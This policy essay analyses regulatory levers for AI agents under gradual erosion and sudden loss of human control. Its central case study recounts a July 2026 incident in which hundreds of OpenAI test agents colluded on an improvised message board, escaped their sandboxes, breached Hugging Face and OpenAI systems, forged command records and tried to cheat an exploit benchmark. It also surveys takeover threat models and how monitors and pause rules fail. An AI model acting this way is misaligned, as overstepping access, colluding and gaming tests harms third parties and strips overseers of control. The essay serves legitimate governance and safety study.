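# Regulatory levers for AI agents under gradual erosion and under a sudden break in human control

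## What slow erosion and a sudden break demand of a rule

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software. For example, a company might tell an agent to cut its cloud bill, and the agent would log in to the provider's console, read the invoices, switch off idle machines and email the finance team. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes agents as systems that plan and execute complex tasks with only limited human involvement. The regulatory problems start with that limited involvement. Each agent has a developer, the company that trains the model, and a deployer, the person or organisation that puts the agent to work. Sometimes one company is both. An agent defects when it acts outside the limits set by those with authority over it, whether it does so because of a bug or as part of a plan.

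A lever is a point at which law or an authorised body can change the behaviour of agents or those responsible for them. One example is a court order that requires a shop to switch off its pricing agent.

Gradual erosion is a slow loss of effective human enforcement through steps that are each too small to provoke a response. Suppose a bank requires a loan officer to approve every loan that its agent proposes. As the volume grows, the officer checks one proposal in ten, then one in a hundred, and eventually reads only the agent's own summary of its work. The rule is still in force but no longer works, and nobody could say exactly when it stopped working. A sudden break is a failure of enforcement in which many agents stop complying at about the same time. For example, ten thousand copies of one model, working in hundreds of firms, might ignore stop commands within the same hour. In July 2026,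 OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in an incident that had some of these features on a small scale.

A rule that works against gradual erosion of human control may be useless against a sudden break, and vice versa. A rule against erosion has to work for years without an obvious emergency, even though the people it applies to mostly find it a nuisance. One meant for a sudden break may go unused for a decade and then have to work within hours.

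### Where the distinction comes from

The first half of *What failure looks like*, an essay that AI safety researcher Paul Christiano posted on LessWrong in March 2019, describes a slow loss of human influence. Machine learning is good at goals that people can measure quickly and much worse at goals they can't. A police force can bring down reported crime by preventing crime or by suppressing complaints, and a system that learns by trial and error to lower the reported figure gets the same reward for either. For a while people patch the measures and add restrictions. When the patching gets too complex for unaided humans, they automate it, but the automated process is itself optimized for a measurable target. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

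The second half is about a sudden collapse. Training could produce systems that seek influence, because scoring well in training would help them gain it. Such systems would behave well for as long as doing so served that aim. Eventually society might become unable to recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together, and from then on good behaviour would no longer help them. Christiano expects the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few systems would fail first and the disruption would cause others to fail. He does not claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default.

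The economist Robin Hanson objected, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, that this fear does not fit what economists know about agency failures. In economics, an agent is anyone whom a principal pays for help. When the principal cannot see everything that agents know and do, they can earn extra pay and the principal may get less of what he wanted, but that is far from losing everything. As Carlier and Davidson report in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Stuart Armstrong argued in reply that the economic literature assumes enforceable contracts, and that institutions may not be able to enforce them against advanced AI. Armstrong's own post, *And the AI would have got away with it too*, is more cautious. He doubts that anyone can count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents, but says the question needs its own exploration. Hanson's objection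 therefore depends on whether courts and regulators can still find and stop a defecting agent. If they can't, the economics of ordinary agents is a poor guide to what happens next.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of human control that requires no hostile or influence-seeking AI and no jump in capability. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without human labour and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always been there. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and officials apply the law with some discretion. A government that relies on income tax has to keep its taxpayers productive, whereas oil states, which live on rents, have less need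 to listen to their citizens. If AI takes over the work, each of these checks on power weakens, even if nobody planned it.

This makes Kulveit and colleagues rather pessimistic about regulation. A rule that mandates human oversight, or limits what AI may do alone, reduces the value AI can bring. The greater the loss, the stronger the incentive to get round the rule. They therefore expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps, though possibly important ones.

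*How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on the legal identity and liability of AI agents, answers the worry about gradual loss of control by arguing that humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. In the LessWrong discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter raised a similar doubt about the economic argument, saying that surely somebody, whether shareholders, taxpayers or corrupt politicians, ends up very rich and able to choose what to consume. Both points have force today. Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated the point about voting, and they reply that elections can continue while politicians rely on AI systems to advise them on what to legislate, how to write it and even what the law is. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that institutions are enough to protect people only while the AI's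 dependence on humans, plus what it would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share that humans need.

This framing is useful, but applying it to a real economy would require measuring those quantities, and the evidence for erosion is generally thin. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the International AI Safety Report, mentions initial findings that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking. Those findings are about individuals and don't show that regulators are losing the ability to regulate.

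*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), gives the clearest definitions of sudden and gradual risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk is a build-up of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In her example, set in 2040, years of manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and lost jobs have left countries fragile when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and a public that no longer trusts anything it reads cannot organise a response. Kasirzadeh argues that decisive risks call for central control and quick reaction, while accumulative risks call for many monitoring bodies, sector by sector, that share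 data much as financial regulators do when they track systemic risk.

Her two categories roughly correspond to a sudden break and gradual erosion, but she is writing about the end of civilisation, and enforcement can erode or break without civilisation ending. If nobody can switch off a payments system for a week, for example, that is a sudden break, but with luck it causes only expense and inconvenience.

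Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenarios in both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. contain only feedback that makes matters worse. The people in them slide towards disaster without organising, striking or revolting, though people have resisted in the past. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and creative workers have already gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. The objection is a little too strong against Kasirzadeh, who allows for local recoveries and asks at what point negative feedback can no longer contain the process. Jedlička also concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. But the gap he identifies is real, because strikes, lawsuits and elections slow the process, and any estimate that leaves them out will overstate how fast levers weaken.

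### Why erosion can come first

Slow erosion can lead to a sudden break, so a legislator does not have to bet on one or the other. In Christiano's essay, once influence-seeking systems are established, the slow decline can quickly become a total loss of control. In his most telling example, armies, police forces and bureaucracies automate bit by bit, until one day military leaders issue an order and find that it is ignored. They panic and respond, but the response runs into the same problem.

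Suppose a law lets a minister order a model switched off. In the first year the model answers customers' questions, and a day without it does little harm. Five years later it runs payrolls, dispatches ambulances and schedules power stations. The minister's legal power is the same, but using it now hurts the public as much as it hurts the model's owner, so she will hesitate. Meanwhile, the inspectorate that would advise her has handed its inspections to agents, and the people who could do them by hand have retired. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that after enough delegation people have no other options and cannot roll the changes back, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, AI systems included, does not want them to.

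*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls the condition in between a "state of vulnerability". It exists once a sufficiently capable AI system has, or could get, enough access, permissions and resources to cause a loss of control. Misalignment or a malfunction then triggers the loss. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise defines gradual loss of control as a weakening that lasts until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. That definition follows Kasirzadeh's almost phrase by phrase, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. All of these works argue for the sequence, but none reports an observed case of it from start to finish.

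A limited break might also come first and frighten legislators into repairing levers they had allowed to weaken, as Jedlička expects. But Christiano argues that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may get no medium-sized ones as a warning. The levers for a large break would then not be seriously tested until that break happened.

The timing of legislation matters for the same reason. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should pass token taxes before AI revenue replaces revenue from workers, because after that governments will have lost the incentive to look after citizens. The argument also applies to any other lever that costs powerful people money.

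### Six questions for every lever

Six questions cover what a lever needs under gradual erosion and in a sudden break. The most important things under erosion are what triggers the lever and whether it keeps working, while in a sudden break they are its speed and reach.

1. What triggers it? A sudden break supplies its own trigger, if a late one. Erosion offers no single event big enough, so a lever against it has to run on a schedule or on a slow-moving measurement. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make and the scale of unsupervised AI spending.

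2. Who must act? It may be a judge, a minister, a company's safety team or an engineer on the night shift. A lever that needs three of them to agree is slower than one that needs only the engineer, and harder to abuse.

3. What is the response time? The clock starts when the defection starts and stops when the lever takes effect, so it includes the time that people need to notice and to decide. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, the international report warns that the autonomy of agents makes it harder for humans to intervene before failures cause harm.

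4. Is it a bulk action? A bulk action is one enforcement act that stops many agents together, such as stopping a model or revoking a credential that they share. Without one, enforcers have to work through the agents case by case, and everything depends on their throughput, the number of agents they can identify and stop in a given time.

5. Does it need cooperation from the party it restrains? That party may be the agent, its deployer or its developer. A duty to report one's own failures leans heavily on the honesty of whoever failed. A cut power cable does not.

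6. Does it decay when unused? Staff forget procedures, contact lists go stale, and dependence raises the price of acting. Some levers stay sharp because people pull them every week. Others exist only on paper until the emergency.

Five levers recur in the laws and proposals of 2026. Incident reporting requires developers or deployers to tell an authority when an agent has caused harm or come close to it. Deployer liability makes whoever deploys an agent legally responsible for the damage it does. Agent identity and registration give each agent an identifier and link it to a person or company that is responsible for it. A threshold-triggered pause requires a developer to halt training or release when a tripwire is reached, meaning a condition fixed in advance, such as a dangerous score on a capability test. Shutdown stops agents from outside, at the level of the model, the network or the power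 supply.

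## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face that lasted about three days. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI calls it the first known case of a collective of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The break-in grew out of behaviour that had been spreading among OpenAI's agents for two months. Staff had seen parts of it and let it continue.

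OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of the agents. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. It ran each agent in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment without direct internet access. The agents shared one service, a store called Artifactory from which they fetched software packages, and it was the weak point throughout the incident.

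The breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and an internal research model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and had never meant to release it.

### Two months of small signs

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it could not reach. It left a note in the package store asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Over the following days, other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into an improvised message board. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

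By 26 May some agents had found a way from the store to the open internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed unauthorized internet access and an agent using the board. OpenAI reports no subsequent action.

On 26 June, agents gave themselves administrator rights over the store. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but a likely one is that a hacking test is supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking, so the alert may have seemed normal.

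Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic caused an outage in the store. Responders investigated the next day, found the administrator-level compromise, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store was running early on 6 July, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The repair fixed the vulnerability that responders had found. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know that the message board existed or what it meant, although on-call staff had seen it nine days earlier. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

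Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Each sign could be read as harmless and got little or no response, and nobody considered them together. Gradual erosion works the same way, but over a longer period than these eight weeks. The comparison is limited because nobody depended on these agents, so stopping the run on 27 June would only have delayed a test result.

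Waiting also made the agents' behaviour worse. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when the board and the internet route were open, and training rewards whatever gets a task done. When the company later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents had stayed roughly flat, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents passing each other data they should not have had, had risen sharply. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July. The slow phase therefore helped to cause the fast one, as one would expect from Christiano's essay, though the mechanism was much more ordinary than the one he describes.

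### The break

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face logins that users had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July agents got a Hugging Face server to return internal data, and by that afternoon they were running their own commands on the company's machines. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of servers. They took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. Dubach, a blogger who relays Hugging Face's forensic timeline, counts 17,613 recorded actions.

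At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. Nobody has publicly explained why. On 13 July, Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents and got the cloud company Modal to lock them out of a customer's workspace they had been using as a base.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not whose model powered it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

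OpenAI's next alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, was about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, not Hugging Face. Responders began to stop the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents took over a host machine, created an administrator account and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and they called Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation. OpenAI went public on 21 July. Luck played a large part, because OpenAI made the connection only through its agents still misbehaving a week later and targeting OpenAI itself. If they had all stopped on 13 July, the link would have had to come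 from Hugging Face's logs.

How slow the response was depends on where one starts the clock:

| Starting point | Date in 2026 | Days until containment on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| First post on the message board | 12 May | 69 |
| An internal team notices the board and the internet access | about 26 May | 55 |
| Alert after which the run continues | 27 June | 23 |
| Responders find the administrator-level compromise | 5 July | 15 |
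| Agents get into Hugging Face | 11 July | 9 |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 16 July | 4 |

OpenAI dates containment to 20 July, but its table of events shows responders stopping runs on the evening of the 19th. Using the earlier date would shorten each response time by a day. If the unauthorised board counts as a defection, the response took 69 days. For the attack on Hugging Face alone, it took nine days. On either count, the agents did most of the harm in less than a day.

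### What three outsiders found in six days

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days on OpenAI's premises, spread over three visits. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and from a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files.

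OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. About 1,200 of them found the board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Once the attack was under way, it drew in over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours.

The agents went into Hugging Face to help them cheat on ExploitGym tasks. Many of these tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model at OpenAI. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers by a forbidden route, but their reasoning shows that they expected a second check on how they had got them. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about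 how to fool that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the check did not exist, so the agents could have submitted their forged answers and received full marks.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had not knowingly been hacking, and cited a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent was mapping out what it could do and behaving rather cautiously. The transcripts, which came later, make it hard to maintain that the agents were not knowingly hacking. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the attack was out of bounds. One reasoned that the exploit was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. Only one agent declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. A lever that relies on agents to report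 each other would therefore have failed in this case.

These findings have serious limits, most of which Wijk and colleagues state themselves. OpenAI set the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them. That left out the events of May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards, its response and its planned repairs. The parts of the timeline that matter most for judging OpenAI's staff therefore rest on the company's word. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, although the investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also admit that they considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in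 drafting.

Nobody could read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, in six days, so the investigators had agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues caught the reading agents making errors and taking the attackers' side rather uncritically, and cannot rule out that the reading agents lied. The headline counts are better supported than the anecdotes. When the investigators traced 100 random messages back to their senders, 99 came from agents in their set, so they had probably seen nearly all the agents that mattered.

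One critic faulted OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent review. The critic wanted the law to require companies to undergo such investigations after any incident above a fixed severity, and to give investigators the kind of access that air-crash investigators get. METR also wants a fuller inquiry than this one. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry would trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes address the cause, which might take weeks or months.

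### What stopping took

In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six pods (running units of software) that agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. The agents had left all of these behind, and someone had to find each one.

Stopping the agents themselves was simpler, because OpenAI could use bulk actions. It blocked ExploitGym from running, which stopped every agent on that test. It also cut the research environment's outbound network access and its access to the package store. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report an agent that resisted a human's order to stop. The agents ran on OpenAI's machines, under its software, so once its engineers decided to act, they could contain the agents. Enforcers will find it harder to stop agents on rented or stolen computers.

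Even with these advantages, OpenAI needed several attempts to switch off one model. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads of the research model's family were shut down, and had locked away the model weights. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and inference for the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, nine days after containment began, staff found and shut down another checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, which they had missed because it had little traffic. A government that orders a company to stop a model relies on the company's list of copies, and OpenAI's list was incomplete.

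Clearing up what agents leave behind matters as much as stopping them. Most of the attackers disappeared on 12 July, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. On 19 July, agents that ran on a different internal model and had taken no part in the original break-in found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store. They used it to regain administrator access.

### A pause within 30 minutes

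OpenAI has since introduced monitors that read the agents' reasoning and actions, and should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. OpenAI now expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The company is also building a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

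If this rule had applied on 27 June, the responders could hardly have called the alert false, because they had traced the scan to real agents on an improvised board. The default would therefore have been to pause the run, which actually continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Even if notification and decision had each taken the full 30 minutes, the pause would have come about an hour after the flag, well within the 13 hours the agents needed to spread through Hugging Face.

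OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Some forged the record of their commands, but Wijk and colleagues found none that tried to doctor its reasoning. However, OpenAI tested the monitor against an attack it had already studied, and it does not say how many false alarms the same settings would produce. The outside investigators had no mandate to check the claim.

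OpenAI's staff had an alert 14 days before the breach, and an internal team had noticed the board about 46 days before, but no rule required them to pause after a warning. More warning would therefore not have been enough. The pause rule matters more than the monitor, but it is also more likely to weaken over time. A team that gets forty false alarms in a month will be quicker to dismiss the next one, and tired people can interpret "conclusively" loosely. OpenAI wrote the rule, applies it and can change it, and the company does not have to tell anyone outside when staff dismiss an alert.

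### Who stopped the agents

Two levers demonstrably worked, and private companies used both. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut the agents off, and OpenAI stopped its own runs a week later. It is uncertain how much Hugging Face contributed to ending the attack, because the attack had already lost most of its force when many of the agents stopped on 12 July, whatever the cause.

Public authorities hardly appear in accounts of the breach. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues mention a regulator, court or police force that identified the agents, ordered them stopped or helped stop them. Officials would have had little information to act on. Outside OpenAI, only Hugging Face and the firms it had contacted had reason to know of an attack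 before 16 July, and nobody knew whose agents they were until 20 July. By then the agents had been out of Hugging Face's systems for a week.

Each of the public levers would have met a different obstacle. A duty to report incidents might have alerted officials to the events of June, but only if it covered near misses inside a laboratory that had not yet harmed anyone outside. Registration would have helped Hugging Face during the week when it could not identify its attacker, although agents that use stolen logins are unlikely to identify themselves. Liability could have worked only by making the on-call staff or their managers more cautious on 27 June, for fear of later damages. Any rule that applies when a company releases or sells a model would not have covered the main model involved, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

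OpenAI already had the power to shut down its agents and did not use it for weeks. After the breach, a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act proposed giving the state that power, but OpenAI's later training pauses were again its own decisions. An official with a kill switch in June would have needed someone at OpenAI to tell her that a shutdown was needed, and the people who knew about the agents' activity had concluded that it wasn't.

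Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

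## How many defecting agents enforcers can stop at once

OpenAI contained its agents in July by blocking an entire test and cutting off an entire network, so nobody found out how fast it could have stopped the agents one at a time. Three simple models show when that speed, the enforcement throughput, matters. Apart from the 700 attackers of July, the numbers are illustrative round figures chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not estimates.

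### Clearing agents one at a time

If enforcers can stop K agents a day and nothing else changes, clearing N defecting agents takes N/K days. If 20 teams each stop 5 agents a day, K is 100. Each stop takes time because the team has to find the machine the agent runs on, work out whose account it uses, get the owner or the host to act, and check that it has the right agent. At this rate the teams would clear 700 agents in 7 days and 70,000 in 700 days. Clearing 70,000 in a week would take 2,000 teams.

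This assumes that the remaining agents add no new ones. Suppose instead that they grow at a daily rate r of 20%, so that every five agents still running add one more each day, perhaps by starting a copy on another machine. If N agents are running today, tomorrow's number is N + rN − K. The number stays constant when N equals K/r, which is 100/0.2, or 500. The teams can eventually stop all the agents if they start with fewer than 500, though stopping 400 now takes nine days instead of four. With more than 500, the number keeps growing even when all 20 teams work at full capacity. A start of 700 becomes 740 after one day, about 1,740 after ten days and about 48,000 after thirty.

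In this model, delay reduces the number of defecting agents that the teams can stop. If 300 agents defect and the teams start immediately, the teams stop them all in just over five days. If the teams start three days late, they face 518 agents and can no longer stop them all. With a delay of nine days, as in the attack on Hugging Face, the teams could stop an outbreak only if it began with 96 agents or fewer.

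The weakest part of the model is r. The 20% is an assumption, and growth can't continue without limit because agents need computers to run on. On 19 July, agents regained access to OpenAI's package store with keys that earlier agents had left behind, but one case isn't enough to estimate a rate.

Defectors might also multiply by drawing in agents that had been complying. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) tracked 12 traits of four popular language models over more than 3,500 games, and found that agents drifted towards anti-social behaviour just from interacting. Repeating their original instructions often made the drift worse. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models a simulated trading job and an inside tip about a merger. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs, and teams of three did so in 68.2%.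 The teams were also about twice as likely to trade on the tip and then keep lying about it under direct questioning, which in real life would slow down enforcers trying to identify them. Both studies used small groups of rather old models in artificial settings. Their results make a positive r more believable but don't show how large it is.

Stopping an agent may not undo its influence on other agents. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that biased agents in a simulated hiring task continued to influence the group long after they were removed.

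### When defection starts to pay

Deployers sometimes choose to let their agents break a rule, and the risk of punishment affects that choice. The model so far leaves this choice out. Suppose 5,000 firms could each gain g by letting their agents skip a required human check, and any firm the regulator catches pays a sanction s. K is now the number of firms the regulator can sanction in a period, and N is the number that break the rule in that period.

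Suppose N firms break a rule and the regulator can sanction at most K of them. If N is no larger than K, the regulator can sanction every violator. If N is larger, each violator's chance of a sanction is K/N. A firm that cares only about money will break the rule when its gain, g, is larger than that chance times the sanction, s. If s is larger than g, this happens once N exceeds K·s/g. For example, if K is 100 and the sanction is ten times the gain, the threshold is 1,000 firms.

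The same law, penalty and regulator's staff can then lead to two stable outcomes. If 900 firms break the rule, each has an 11% chance of a sanction, so it expects to lose 1.1g to gain g. Violators drop out, the risk for the rest rises, and eventually every firm complies. If 1,100 firms break the rule, the expected loss is only 0.91g. More firms join in, the risk falls further, and eventually all 5,000 break the rule, each with a 2% chance of a sanction.

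The idea comes from research on crime. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, a report to the US National Institute of Justice, compared offenders to prey animals, which find safety in numbers. Kleiman and Beau Kilmer worked out the dynamics in "The Dynamics of Deterrence" (2009), and Kleiman's blog post *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) explains them with an example of two people, Al and Bob. Each can comply with a rule at a cost of $10 or break it and risk a $15 penalty, but the authorities can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each expects to pay $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so neither gains by complying. This matches the formula above, since K·s/g is 1 × 15/10, or 1.5, and two violators exceed that.

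Kleiman's solution needs no extra staff. The authorities announce that they will punish Al if both he and Bob break the rule. Al therefore complies, and Bob does too because he would now be certain to be punished for a violation. The same method works with any number of people, because nobody wants to be the highest-ranked violator on the list. A regulator of AI agents could publish such an order, for instance with the largest deployers at the top. The regulator would still have to detect violations, and the firms would have to believe the threat.

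Sah (1991), in *Social Osmosis and Patterns of Crime*, found similar dynamics through a different mechanism. In his model, people don't know the true risk of punishment, so they estimate it from the information around them. According to the abstract of the 1990 version, this information comes largely from their acquaintances and their own experience. If someone's friends have got away with theft, theft looks safe, so past crime rates affect current ones. This could explain why two groups in similar economic circumstances have different crime rates. It also means a regulator that has recovered its capacity may have to wait for people to notice.

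### Evidence from crime, tax and fishing

The best direct evidence for the capacity model comes from Italian tax audits. In *The tax evasion social multiplier*, Galbiati and Zanella (2012) used audits of about 80,000 small businesses and professionals to estimate what happens when evasion overloads local auditors. They found that an outside shock to average concealed income eventually had about three times its initial effect. This amplification is large but levels off, whereas beyond a tipping point evasion would keep spreading until nearly everybody was evading. The estimate also assumes that overloaded auditors cause the amplification, so it cannot fully rule out other causes. Galbiati and Zanella add that the effect lasts only until the authorities adjust their auditing resources.

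How much offenders influence each other depends on the offence. *Crime and Social Interactions* (1996) inferred the strength of this influence from differences in crime rates between cities. It was strongest for petty crimes such as larceny and car theft and almost negligible for murder and rape. By analogy, skipped checks and missing log files would probably spread among deployers more easily than deliberate sabotage, but this is a guess because the study did not cover software deployment.

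The practical evidence is less encouraging. Kleiman cited HOPE, a Hawaiian probation programme that punishes each violation with a swift, short jail stay, as proof that his principle was feasible. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) reports a randomised trial with 1,504 people in four US states. Police re-arrested 40% of those in the programme and 44% of those on ordinary probation, and the researchers concluded that the programme did not reduce recidivism, though participants missed fewer appointments. The trial tested swift and certain punishment, not the tipping point, and the researchers warned against applying its results to every such programme. Still, the mechanism may have little effect on real people, even though it works in the example of Al and Bob.

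Kleiman also claimed that a temporary increase in enforcement can have a lasting effect if it pushes the system into the outcome where most people comply. Illegal fishing in the North Natuna Sea is a counterexample. According to *From Enforcement to Resilience*, intensified Indonesian patrols reduced illegal fishing, but it returned whenever patrols declined, because the economic incentive remained. A regulator of AI agents should therefore not count on compliance lasting after a temporary increase in enforcement ends.

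Enforcing early is more likely to work. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016), in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, argue that the same enforcement effort has more effect before an illicit market has grown than after. Their result is theoretical, but early enforcement also has more effect in the clearing model, for a different reason.

### A backlog with no emergency

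Gradual erosion can happen without a tipping point or agents that copy themselves. Suppose a regulator receives 105 cases a day and can handle 100. Each day it handles about 95% as many cases as it receives, and the day looks much like the one before. But the backlog grows by 5 cases a day and reaches 1,825 after a year. If the regulator takes cases in order, someone who complains at the end of that year waits about 18 days before anyone looks at the case. After five years, the wait is about three months.

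A little extra staff solves the problem here. One more team, handling 5 cases a day, stops the backlog from growing, and a second clears the year's backlog in the following year. Funding them is difficult because the regulator can never point to a single disaster. The regulator is also under pressure to hide the problem from itself. It can close old files unread, count a standard letter as an investigation, or raise the bar for what counts as a case. This shrinks the backlog on paper, but violators learn that smaller violations now go unpunished.

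A small overload can also grow into a large one. If the number of cases doubles every year from 105 a day while capacity stays at 100, it passes 1,000 a day after a little over three years. In the deterrence model, with a sanction of ten times the gain, the gain from breaking the rule then begins to exceed the expected sanction. Anyone who plotted the backlog would have seen it from the first year.

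### Copies that defect together

The crime models assume that many people decide independently, but ten thousand agents may all run on one model and share its weaknesses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the relevant risk for such a fleet is joint behaviour, because the agents' combined risk can exceed what an institution tolerates even when each agent looks acceptable individually.

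Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 1% chance of defecting on a given day. The average is 100 defections a day, which is just what the 20 teams can stop. If the agents defect independently, the daily number has a standard deviation of about 10, so it nearly always falls between 70 and 130, and a few extra teams could handle the bad days. If all the agents always act alike, none defect on 99 days out of 100 and all 10,000 defect on the remaining day. The average is still 100 a day, but the teams need 100 days to stop them all. A correlation of 0.1 between any two agents is enough to raise the standard deviation to about 315. A regulator that sizes its staff by the average number of incidents will have far too few teams on the worst days if the agents are correlated.

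*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) suggests that copies of a model can act alike without communicating. The researchers put separate copies into groups of four and asked each copy whether to take part in a task meant for a third of the agents. When each copy saw its own random ID number, the groups did about as well as if their members had chosen independently. When all four saw the same number, 91% of the groups running on GPT-6 Sol and 88% of those running on Gemini 3.8 Flash chose unanimously. If the copies had taken part at the same rates but chosen independently, 19% and 22% of the groups would have been unanimous. The copies behaved as if each had turned the number into a rule, such as taking part if it fell in the lowest third of its range. When the researchers told the copies to choose at random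 and independently, 61% and 69% of the groups were still unanimous.

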